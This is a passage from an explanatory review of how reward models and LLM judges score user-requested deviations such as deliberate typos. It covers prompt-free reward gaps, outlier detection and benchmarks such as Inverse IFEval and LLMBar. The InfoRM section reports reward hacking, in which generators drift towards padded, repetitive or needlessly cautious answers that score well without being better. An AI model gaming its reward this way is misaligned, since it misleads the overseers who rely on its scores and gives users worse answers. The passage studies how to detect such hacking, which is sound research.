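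These conditions alone still allow a split that reveals nothing about the model. For example, the prompt-related gap could be plus infinity and the prompt-free gap minus infinity for every prompt and pair. Then $Z$ is always yes and $\tilde Z$ is always no. A constant verdict carries no information, so every term above is zero and both conditions hold.

To exclude this case, Mao and colleagues choose the split that makes $Z$ as unpredictable as possible over the whole dataset (in technical terms, they maximise its entropy). A verdict that is always yes has no entropy, and one that is yes half the time has the most. They prove that the following split is optimal:

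$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtract the prompt-free gap, and what remains favours neither answer on average over the prompts.

Mao and colleagues show that if the prompt-free reward is defined as an answer's average score over prompts, a few extreme scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose one answer scores 1,000,000 under a rare 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while another scores 0 under the rare prompts and 1 under the rest. The first answer averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second wins under 99.9% of prompts. Averaging the verdicts on which answer wins under each prompt avoids this, because no single prompt can count for more than one win.

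### Finding the prompt-free gap by search

The average in the last formula always falls as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a binary search, which needs no extra model, can find the value that brings it to one half. The search tests the midpoint of a range, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats.

Suppose a reward model gives scores between 0 and 8, and compares two versions of a short story, one spelled correctly and the other full of mistakes. Prompt A asks for a story about a holiday, prompt B asks for one for a school magazine, and prompt C asks for one spelled the way a six-year-old would spell it. The correct version leads by 6 points under A, 5 under B and 1 under C. The model therefore gets C wrong. If the three prompts have equal weight, the search starts with the range from −8 to 8 and goes like this:

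| Trial value | $\sigma$ for A | $\sigma$ for B | $\sigma$ for C | Average | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.907 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.553 | 4 to 8 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.259 | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.416 | 4 to 5 |
| 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.029 | 0.490 | 4 to 4.5 |

After a few more steps the search settles at about 4.42, which leaves prompt-related gaps of 1.58 for A, 0.58 for B and −3.42 for C. Prompt C therefore moves the verdict 3.42 points towards the misspelled story, but the prompt-free preference for correct spelling is one point stronger.

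The method measures neglect relative to an assumed set of alternative prompts, so the result depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, the weight should reflect how likely the prompt was to produce both answers. Mao and colleagues can calculate this likelihood when they have access to the model that wrote the answers. For other datasets, they give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If prompt A had 80% of the weight in the example, the prompt-free gap would be about 5.67 instead of 4.42. If it had all the weight, the whole 6-point gap would count as prompt-free.

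### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which comparisons to train on. At each step they compute the gap for a batch of pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. They sort the gaps into a low group and a high group, and keep a running average of the boundary between them. The model trains on pairs below that boundary. The other pairs return to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times.

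A large positive prompt-free gap means the model already prefers the chosen answer without using the prompt, so more training on that pair would mostly strengthen that bias. A negative gap means people chose the answer that the model scores lower without the prompt. Training on such a pair must either increase the effect of the prompt or weaken the existing bias. Someone who asked for misspellings and chose the misspelled story would produce a pair with a negative gap, so the method should favour requested deviations wherever the data contains them.

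They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. They also compared their method with RRM, which adds artificial pairs of prompts and mismatched answers to the training data.

| Base model and training data | Standard training | RRM | Small-gap priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 300,000 mixed comparisons | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
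| Mistral 7B, 300,000 mixed comparisons | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

SHP is a smaller public preference dataset. The gains of 9 or 10 points are consistent and well above the variation between training runs. The new reward models were also better at choosing among a generator's answers. When Llama 3 8B wrote 32 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

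One of their smaller experiments comes close to a crossed test. They took comparisons from SHP and added copies with the verdict reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. The added instruction was to give the shortest possible response if people had chosen the longer answer, and the longest possible response if they had chosen the shorter one. A small Llama model trained on the original comparisons alone scored 52.0% on RewardBench. With the reversed copies mixed in, standard training scored 46.4%, and the model developed a strong prompt-free preference for the answers people had originally rejected. Prioritising small gaps raised the score to 51.6%.

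This result is weaker than it looks. Mao and colleagues explain that their method favoured the original comparisons because these were harder to learn, so some of the recovery probably came from training less on the reversed copies. RewardBench does not measure whether the model learned to follow the length instructions. The experiment also shows that training on reversed pairs does not guarantee that a model will use the prompt, even though it worked well for Pitis and colleagues.

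### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Another remedy is based on the idea that the prompt can be inferred from a good answer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. A language model first turns the answer into a sparse list of features, keeping the 192 strongest. The decoder uses these to predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The error $s$ is the squared distance between the predicted and real embeddings, so a low $s$ means that the answer fits the prompt.

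The decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Features that vary among the four answers, such as length or flattery, don't help predict the prompt the answers share, so the decoder should learn to discount them. In a test on 300 pairs, each with an original answer and a longer or more flattering rewrite, the decoder's error was lower for the original in 87.7% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues then added the error to the reward model's training loss:

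$$-\log\sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

Here $c$ and $r$ denote the chosen and rejected answers, and $k$ sets the effect's strength. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, $s_c - s_r$ is negative and the model needs a wider reward gap to reach the same loss; a narrower gap is enough if it fits worse. In their idealised analysis, the trained model's reward equals the ordinary reward minus $k \cdot s$, so the method gives fit more weight relative to general quality.

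For a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 70,000 comparisons, RewardBench accuracy changed as follows:

| Category | Standard training | With prompt reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| Harder chat | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| All comparisons | 83.2% | 86.8% |

The improvement came from reasoning and harder chat, while ordinary chat and safety got slightly worse. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. A more direct test of whether a model uses the prompt compared a long, relevant answer with a long answer that drifted off topic. The standard 9B model chose the relevant answer 50% of the time, which is chance, and the new model chose it 64.2% of the time.

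Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, go further and base the reward on reconstructing the instruction from the answer. A small language model reads the answer and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The answer's score depends on the words this instruction shares with the real one. If the question is which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is pandas, the model may infer a question about China, which lowers the score.

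The task in RewardBench 2 is to pick the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Across 13 small models, the method averaged 59.6% on the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, against 27.3% for the best way of using the same models as judges. On the subset about following precise instructions, it averaged 23.3%, which is below chance. The inferred instruction probably captures the topic much better than the exact constraints, since a 90-word answer, for example, doesn't reveal that the user set a limit of 100 words.

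That is a problem for requested deviations, which usually concern how something is written rather than its subject. In principle, reconstruction should handle them well, because a story full of childish misspellings suggests a prompt that asked for them, which would match prompt C and clash with prompt A. But a decoder trained on ordinary answers may have learned to ignore spelling. Both teams also had trouble with refusals, where the right answer departs from what the user literally asked for. Wang and colleagues left the safety subset out of their tests, and Lu and colleagues switch off their extra term when the chosen answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

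### When a prompt-free preference is legitimate

The case for a pleasing default in pictures also applies to text, since most users want fluent, correct writing but few ask for it. Mao and colleagues nevertheless describe large prompt-free gaps as prejudice and consider a model with small gaps ideal.

That ideal is too strict, by their own definition. Suppose that 19 out of 20 plausible prompts call for the correctly spelled story and one calls for the misspelled story. A flawless evaluator might give the correct version a lead of 5 points under the 19 prompts and a deficit of 5 points under the other. The prompt-free gap $c$ must then satisfy

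$$19\,\sigma(5 - c) + \sigma(-5 - c) = 10$$

which gives $c \approx 4.9$. This evaluator never makes a mistake, yet its prompt-free gap is larger than the 4.42 of the flawed model in the earlier example. The difference is in how far each can move when the request calls for it. The flawless evaluator has a prompt-related gap of −9.9 under the unusual prompt, enough to reverse the verdict, while the flawed one manages only −3.42.

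A prompt-free preference is therefore legitimate as a default. It causes a false penalty only when a request for a deviation changes the score too little to outweigh the preference, as often happens when HPSv3 scores images for prompts that request ugliness. Developers have to test prompts that oppose a default to find out whether it does harm, because they can't determine this from the size of the prompt-free gap.

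Another approach removes only preferences that nobody wants to defend. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) names the unwanted attributes in advance (length, flattery and formatting) and penalises mutual information between them and the model's preferences. This leaves the preference for correct spelling alone, so it would also leave any false penalty on requested misspellings. It could also create new false penalties. If the training prompts ask for brevity more often than for length, the preferences of a reward model that correctly scores answers against those requests will correlate with length, and the method will penalise that correlation.

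### What the benchmark gains measure

RewardBench contains few requests for deviant outputs, so higher accuracy on it does not show that a model will stop penalising such outputs when they are requested. Zhou and Li object that benchmarks of this kind assume one universal preference, because they give a generic prompt and compare answers by overall quality. A model can do well on such comparisons by scoring general quality and largely ignoring the request. Mao and colleagues found that even some models with state-of-the-art benchmark results neglect the prompt. To show that the new training methods help with requested deviations, researchers would have to run a crossed test on the retrained models, with requests for bad spelling, false statements or clumsy prose.

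Making scores more responsive to the prompt is not enough either, because the model may respond to the wrong thing, such as the wording. Zhou and Li wrote each request in three ways with the same meaning and checked whether a reward model ranked the four candidate answers identically each time. A model that ignored the prompt would always give the same ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy in their test, did so in only 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to rank the answers, was almost as accurate but gave the same ranking in only 16%.

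## Whether detecting unusual outputs can reveal failures

A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike any it was trained on, because its training didn't determine how to score them. Developers can leave the reward model unchanged and add *out-of-distribution detection*, which automatically flags outputs unlike the model's training data, in the hope of catching failures. Requested deviations are also unusual, so the detector has to distinguish them from failures.

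### How InfoRM flags reward-hacked answers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called InfoRM with a built-in detector for unusual outputs. The detector targets *reward hacking*, in which training pushes a generator towards answers that score well without being better. The hacked answers in the paper are mostly long-winded, repetitive or needlessly cautious. In one example, a generator explained which soil suits a cactus, then gave advice about moving succulents outdoors.

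InfoRM squeezes its input through a narrow passage before scoring it. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra layer, turns the input into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the reward from that list alone. Training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the input, $S$ is the compressed list, $Y$ is the person's choice between two answers and $I$ is mutual information. The first term grows as the list gets better at predicting the choice. The second lowers the total for any other detail that the list retains, and $\beta$ sets how much.

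To define "ordinary", Miao and colleagues take answers from the generator as it stood before reinforcement learning. They compute the mean $\mu$ of those answers' lists and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new answer with list $s$ is then

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

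The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. Suppose the list had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An answer 10 units from the mean on the first number has a distance of 1. An answer 5 units from the mean on the second has a distance of 5, although its Euclidean distance is smaller.

If ordinary answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each number in the list. This gives each new answer a p-value, the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. In the two-number example, the p-values are 0.61 and about 0.000004. With 128 numbers, ordinary answers have an average squared distance of 128, and a threshold of $p < 0.01$ flags any answer above about 168. Miao and colleagues call the flagged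 share of a generator's answers the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, which should be about 1% for ordinary answers.

They tested the method on four generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets, with GPT-4 labelling each answer as hacked or normal. Throughout, normal answers stayed close to the ordinary ones, and hacked answers lay much further away. In a comparison on one generator and dataset, Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups clearly, while Euclidean distances overlapped heavily and cosine distances bunched near zero. In the internal representation of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so the compression seems to matter for detection.

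The separation looks wide in these plots, but without detection rates we can't tell how many hacked answers the 0.01 threshold would miss or how many good ones it would flag.

### What the distance would do with a requested oddity

Suppose a user asks for a story spelled the way a six-year-old would spell it, and gets one. Miao and colleagues did not test requests like this, and it seems nobody has published such a test, so we can only reason from how the method works.

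A faithful answer to an odd request will most likely trigger a false alarm. The compressed list could carry some trace of the request, since the prompt is normally part of the input. But $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ pool answers to all sorts of prompts, so the distance measures how rare the combination of request and answer is, not whether the answer fits the request. An odd request with a faithful answer is a rare combination. Miao and colleagues also drop the most extreme reference answers so that the rest fit the normal distribution better, and this step might well remove any faithful answers to strange requests.

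The story might also not trigger the alarm because the encoder failed to register the misspelling. The encoder keeps only information that helped predict people's choices in training. If the training data contained few requests for misspelling, the encoder may have kept little information about spelling or requests about it, and it could represent the story much like an ordinary answer.

Checking the method against GPT-4's labels would not show whether it can distinguish intended deviation from error, because the labels have a similar weakness. GPT-4's instructions count severe repetition as hacking and make no exception for users who asked for it. A poem that repeats one line twenty times at the user's request would therefore count as hacking.

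False alarms do more harm once developers train on them. Miao and colleagues subtracted $\gamma D_M$ from the reward during reinforcement learning and found that $\gamma = 0.1$ worked best. If two answers have equal rewards, but one is at an ordinary distance of 11 and the other is at 30, this penalty puts the second 1.9 points behind. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to an 87% preference for the first. If the second answer is the childish story that the user wanted, the penalty is a mistake.

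The penalty does help on ordinary prompts. With Llama 2 7B and prompts about harmful topics, GPT-4 preferred the generator trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties. On prompts that asked for help, the margin was narrower, at 28.2% to 24.2%.

### Likelihood and likelihood ratios

Older detectors used a generative model to assign each new item a probability, then flagged items with a low $\log p(y)$. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this rule can fail badly. Image models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. Smooth, simple images are easy to predict whatever they show. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so a likelihood detector could pass the kind of padded answer that InfoRM flags.

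Ren and colleagues proposed a repair the same year. They trained a second model on corrupted copies of the data, so that it learned mainly general background statistics, and scored each item by the difference

$$\log p(y) - \log p_{\text{background}}(y)$$

This is a log-likelihood ratio. Anything that makes an item easy for both models cancels out, and the remainder reflects what is distinctive about the training data.

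### Rare overall and rare given the request

The quantity $\log p(y)$ measures how common an output is across all requests, whereas $\log p(y \mid x)$ measures how common it is among answers to the request $x$. They are related by

$$p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

A strange output can therefore be rare overall merely because few people ask for it.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 asks for misspelled text, that the generator complies 60% of the time, and that it misspells unasked in 0.2% of other cases. A million answers then divide as follows:

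| | Misspelled | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| User asked for misspellings | 600 | 400 |
| User did not | 1,998 | 997,002 |

Of the 2,598 misspelled answers, 600 (about 23%) were requested. A detector that flags every misspelled answer is wrong about all 600. It also fails to flag the 400 correctly spelled answers given to users who asked for misspellings, because nothing about those answers is unusual. The detector is therefore wrong on all 1,000 requests for misspellings and right on everything else, for an overall accuracy of 99.9%.

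The detector's flags become less useful as the generator improves. If unrequested misspellings fell to 0.02%, there would be about 200 of them, and users would have requested the misspellings in 75% of the flagged answers.

Switching to $\log p(y \mid x)$ is only a limited fix if the probability comes from the generator itself, because it then measures what the generator usually does, even when that means ignoring the request. For example, if a generator asked for misspellings gives a misspelled answer with probability 0.6 and a clean one with probability 0.4, neither is rare, so the clean answer doesn't stand out as a failure. If the generator complied only 10% of the time, the compliant answer would be the unusual one.

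Taking the difference between the two quantities works better, at least in this example:

| Answer | $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$ |
|---|---|
| Misspelled, requested | 5.44 |
| Misspelled, not requested | −0.26 |
| Clean, misspellings requested | −0.91 |
| Clean, misspellings not requested | 0.0006 |

Both kinds of correct answer get positive scores, and both kinds of failure get negative ones. The signs stay the same at 10% compliance, since the request still makes misspelling much more likely than usual. But the scores for unrequested misspellings and ordinary clean answers are close, so small errors in the estimated probabilities could reverse their order.

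By Bayes' theorem, the same difference equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$, which measures how much easier the request is to guess after seeing the answer. Scoring an answer by reconstructing its prompt relies on the same relationship, so in real text this difference may also reflect the topic far more than the spelling.

### Unusual writing, good and bad

In creative writing, an unusual expression that nobody requested may be the best line on the page, rather than a fault as in the misspelling example. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker*, and two open language models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest from summaries of the originals. The writers marked whether each expression made sense alone, made sense in context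 and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests. The definition of fitting the context allowed deliberate oddity, as in surreal writing.

Saakyan and colleagues compared these verdicts with *n-gram novelty*, which measures how rarely a sequence of words occurs in a large collection of text. They searched the models' training data, which runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and expressed the result as *perplexity*:

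$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, and a higher value means a less predictable text.

About 91% of the judgments on expressions in the top quarter for novelty did not rate them as creative. This partly reflects how scarce creative expressions are overall, as only about 7% of ratings called an expression novel at all. The odds of a creative rating still roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in log perplexity, so rarity provided some information. But about 25% of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only common words but which a writer praised for what it conveyed about a relationship.

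Rarity was also an inconsistent sign of failure. Each standard deviation increase in log perplexity cut the odds that an expression made sense in context by about 38% in OLMo-2's passages and about 16% in OLMo's, but made no detectable difference in the human passages. A detector tuned on a weak model's output might therefore learn to treat unusual phrasing as a mistake and misclassify a skilled writer's phrasing.

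Perplexity did no better on whole texts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, assembled creative and uncreative examples in three fields and measured the perplexity of each, with these means and standard deviations:

| Field | Creative | Uncreative |
|---|---|---|
| Story plots | 7.03 ± 3.97 | 7.36 ± 4.03 |
| Practical problem-solving | 13.98 ± 4.65 | 14.11 ± 4.85 |
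| Research papers | 8.62 ± 1.62 | 8.50 ± 1.59 |

The averages differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and in two of the three fields the creative examples were slightly more predictable. If the scores were normally distributed, a creative text would have the higher perplexity between 48% and 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The labels in this test are coarse. Plots were labelled creative if people wrote them and uncreative if language models did, while research was labelled creative if a machine-learning conference accepted it and uncreative if the conference rejected it. A different measure, based on how much of a text's wording also appears on the web, did separate the two groups of plots, with averages of 0.72 and 0.53. It failed in the other two fields, so it may have detected the difference between human and machine prose rather than creativity.

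A rule that judges text by its rarity will either penalise good original work or credit accidental errors as creative. The second risk is greater when judges rate nonsense as literature.

### Raters' preference for typical text

People's ratings might correct for this if raters were neutral about how conventional an answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they are not. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data *typicality bias*. They model the reward learned from ratings as

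$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $p_{\text{base}}$ is its probability under a language model without preference training, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another (both ±0.07). If $\alpha$ is treated as a Bradley-Terry score, 0.57 means that raters choosing between two equally useful answers would pick the more predictable one about 64% of the time when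 its tokens were on average 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's.

However, equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. A clearly organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict, so some of the estimated bias may reflect good judgment. The measure also depends on the prompt, so a misspelled story need not count as atypical when the user asked for one. The formula lowers that story's score only if the base model assigns misspellings a low probability even with that prompt. These results therefore suggest that raters favour the most typical of several answers that meet a request, but they do not show that raters penalise requested deviations as such.

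Training then magnifies the advantage. Let $\beta$ be the weight on the usual penalty for drifting from the base model (it is unrelated to InfoRM's $\beta$). For answers of equal real usefulness, the generator that best trades reward against this penalty satisfies

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model tells a plain joke 60% of the time and an equally good strange one 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $\gamma$ is 5, and the trained generator tells the plain joke 88% of the time. Asking a generator for several answers, each with a probability, can recover some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for a single answer.

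A detector that flags unusual outputs errs in the same direction as raters who favour typical ones. If a reward model trained on those raters' choices gives an unusual answer a low score and the detector also flags it, the flag adds little independent evidence that the answer is bad.

### Using the alarm to call for a second look

Detecting unusual outputs is more useful for warning that a score may be unreliable than for judging the output itself. For example, it can help monitor a training run. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in reinforcement learning, then climbed sharply as reward hacking set in. When they used this share to decide when to stop training, a generator trained on a standard reward model improved substantially. Unusual outputs that prompts request have little effect on this measure, because the mix of prompts stays roughly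 constant during a run. In the misspelling example, even perfect compliance would add only 400 flagged answers per million, so a sharp rise must come mostly from something else.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists outliers and estimates of reward uncertainty among the signals for stopping training early. It also cautions that reducing optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward signal. A developer who stops in time still has a reward model that scores unusual requests inaccurately.

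For individual outputs, the alarm can decide who does the judging. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model that reads a prompt and two answers together and estimates how much better one answer is. It divides that estimate by an uncertainty value:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ represents the whole comparison, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix computed from the training comparisons. The product $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ grows as a comparison gets further from the training data, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. If $u$ is below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's estimate, and if it is above, the system sends the comparison to a slower and more expensive LLM judge.

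On two benchmarks, the reward model's accuracy fell as $u$ rose, and $u$ was higher on data unlike the model's training set. Sending the uncertain comparisons to the judge raised accuracy more than sending the same number chosen at random. A judge can be much more accurate than a reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether evaluators notice small content errors despite distracting differences in style, the judge DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%, while a leading reward model scored 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

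The value $u$ leaves out uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing, since a stronger judge cannot resolve differences in taste. People may disagree in this way about some requests for ugly or strange work.

This arrangement suits requested deviations better than a penalty does, because an unusual answer only prompts a second check. It could also catch the 400 clean answers that a spelling check misses, because the representation covers the prompt as well as the answers, and a rare request could raise $u$ even when both answers look normal. If the alarm flagged all 1,000 requests for misspelling and all 1,998 unrequested misspellings, the judge would examine only 0.3% of the million answers.

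Xu and colleagues did not test such requests, and a reward model whose scores barely depend on the prompt might not detect a strange one either. Referral to the judge also helps only if the judge receives the request and evaluates the output against it when the user has asked for something bad.

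## Requests for deliberate mistakes in text

Most research on requests for deliberate mistakes in text tests the models that write the answers, not the judges that grade them. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the main benchmark of this kind, contains 1,012 instructions that conflict with habits models pick up in training.

### Eight kinds of unusual instruction

Developers often train language models on example answers, and annotators make these correct, tidy and well spelled. The Inverse IFEval team listed such conventions and reversed them to get eight categories, with half of the items in English and half in Chinese:

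| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Explain traffic lights in three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer only from a passage that credits H.G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles* |
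| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database export command with no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
| Question correction | 90 | Choose from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519 when the right answer is 1520 |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Say how far two runners went on a 400-metre path, ignoring their speeds |
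| Mid-turn modification | 108 | Answer only the last question in a prompt that cancels the earlier ones |

Experts wrote the first questions, and colleagues from other departments had to approve each one unanimously. Language models then generated many more across 23 subjects. After automatic filtering, experts checked the remaining questions for ambiguity and wrote a rubric for each. The team compares the questions to IQ tests, which measure an ability with puzzles nobody meets in daily life, and does not claim that people need such answers in practice.

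A judge can't grade these items with one general rule about falsehoods. In the Baskervilles item, the model should repeat the passage's false claim because the user asked for an answer based only on the passage. But the correct reply to the item with four wrong options points out the flaw, since the prompt contains no request to ignore it.

The published scores are for the models that answered. OpenAI's o3 did best in English, at 75.7%. When asked for deliberately incorrect answers in English, o3-mini scored 93.9% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%. Reasoning before answering seems to help. On requested typos, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 56.6%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary version. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better.

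### What the judge's 98% leaves out

To check the judge, the team had experts grade two model answers to each question. The first judge agreed with the experts on 88% of answers. The team then chose the most accurate judge model and a prompt layout for each category, and added explanations of the scoring with a few graded examples. Accuracy rose to 98%.

*Inverse IFEval* reports the judge's overall accuracy as 98% but doesn't break it down by category, so accuracy could be much lower in some categories. With two answers to each of 1,012 questions, a 2% error rate means about 40 wrong grades among 2,024 answers. Only 172 of those answers belong to the category on textual flaws. If all 40 wrong grades fell there, the judge's accuracy on requested typos would be about 76%. This is the extreme case, but the published figure doesn't rule it out. The paper also doesn't report how many of the wrong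 grades were false penalties, or describe a separate set of answers for the final check. If the team measured accuracy on the same answers it had used to choose the judges and prompts, the 98% figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy.

Even a 2% error rate can matter when a model gets many attempts. In one experiment, the team took the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each question, and four of five models approached or passed 90%. If a model fails all 32 times and the judge passes each failure with an independent probability of 2%, the chance that at least one failure passes is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%. The judge's mistakes are probably not independent, so the real inflation may be smaller.

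### A sentence with one mistake too many

Claude Opus 4's answer to the traffic-light question shows why these items are hard to grade. Its third sentence should have contained exactly three typos, but it has four: "colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty". Any three of them would have met the request, so a judge has to count the typos to find the error and can't just check each one separately.

Two simple ways of judging the sentence both go wrong somewhere:

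| Typos in the sentence | Judge that rewards clean spelling | Judge that accepts any typos | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | pass | fail |

If a user asks for a sentence with exactly three typos, an evaluator that rewards clean spelling will wrongly penalize a correct response. One that accepts any typos will wrongly credit a sentence with four, because the extra typo looks as deliberate as the others.

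The judge therefore has to count, and small lapses in attention spoil an exact count. Suppose it notices each typo with independent probability $p$ and never raises a false alarm. It will find exactly three typos in the faulty sentence, and wrongly pass it, with probability

$$4p^3(1-p)$$

The judge will find all three deliberate mistakes in a correct sentence with probability $p^3$. If $p$ is 0.9, the judge passes 29% of faulty sentences and only 73% of correct ones. If $p$ is 0.98, the figures are 7.5% and 94%.

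Requested mistakes must also be in the right place. Claude's answer should have had one typo in the first sentence and two in the second. The first sentence has at most one ("accidents and intersections", where "at" would make more sense than "and"), and the second has none. The team's note on this failure mentions only the third sentence, so people can overlook misplaced or missing mistakes too.

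Finally, the text must contain no mistakes beyond those requested. Another item asks for typos in six listed adjectives and forbids any other change to the passage, so a judge must compare the answer with the original word by word to catch accidental errors. To grade deliberately wrong answers, the judge must also know the right ones. When the model Doubao 1.6 was told to get only one of five questions right, it got all five right, which would earn full marks under an ordinary marking scheme.

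### The same answers under opposite requests

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier benchmark, LLMBar, that tests the judges themselves on 419 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair follows the instruction, and the other departs from it but often looks better, for example because its tone is more engaging. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of a sample. On the 319 pairs designed to mislead judges, the best GPT-4 setup averaged 82.8% accuracy, while several weaker judges scored below 50%, which suggests that they favored the wrong answers for their polish.

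A smaller experiment in the same work is a crossed test of deliberately bad answers. Zeng and colleagues paired a helpful answer with an unhelpful one that GPT-4 had written on purpose. Judges compared the two under the original instruction and again under a version that asked for an unhelpful answer. These are their accuracies with a basic prompt:

| Judge | Helpful answer requested | Unhelpful answer requested |
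|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 98.3% | 80.5% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 99.2% | 20.3% |
| Falcon 180B | 97.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.2% | 5.9% |

GPT-4 reversed its preference nearly every time, while Llama 2 almost always chose the helpful answer under both instructions. ChatGPT's figure is low partly because the researchers had used ChatGPT to filter for difficult pairs. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes lowered their scores. PaLM 2 fell from 80.5% to 51.7%, often because its reasoning favoured the helpful answer and ignored the request for the opposite.

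GPT-4 did much worse when the request set a precise requirement. In 89 further pairs, the instruction required, for example, exactly 23 words or no letter "f", and allowed lower quality for the sake of complying. GPT-4 chose the compliant answer 46.6% of the time with the basic prompt and 55.6% with the best one, where guessing would give 50%. So even in 2023 a strong judge could prefer a bad answer on request, but it could not reliably check small details, and judging a text that should contain exactly three typos requires both abilities.

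### Checking one requirement at a time

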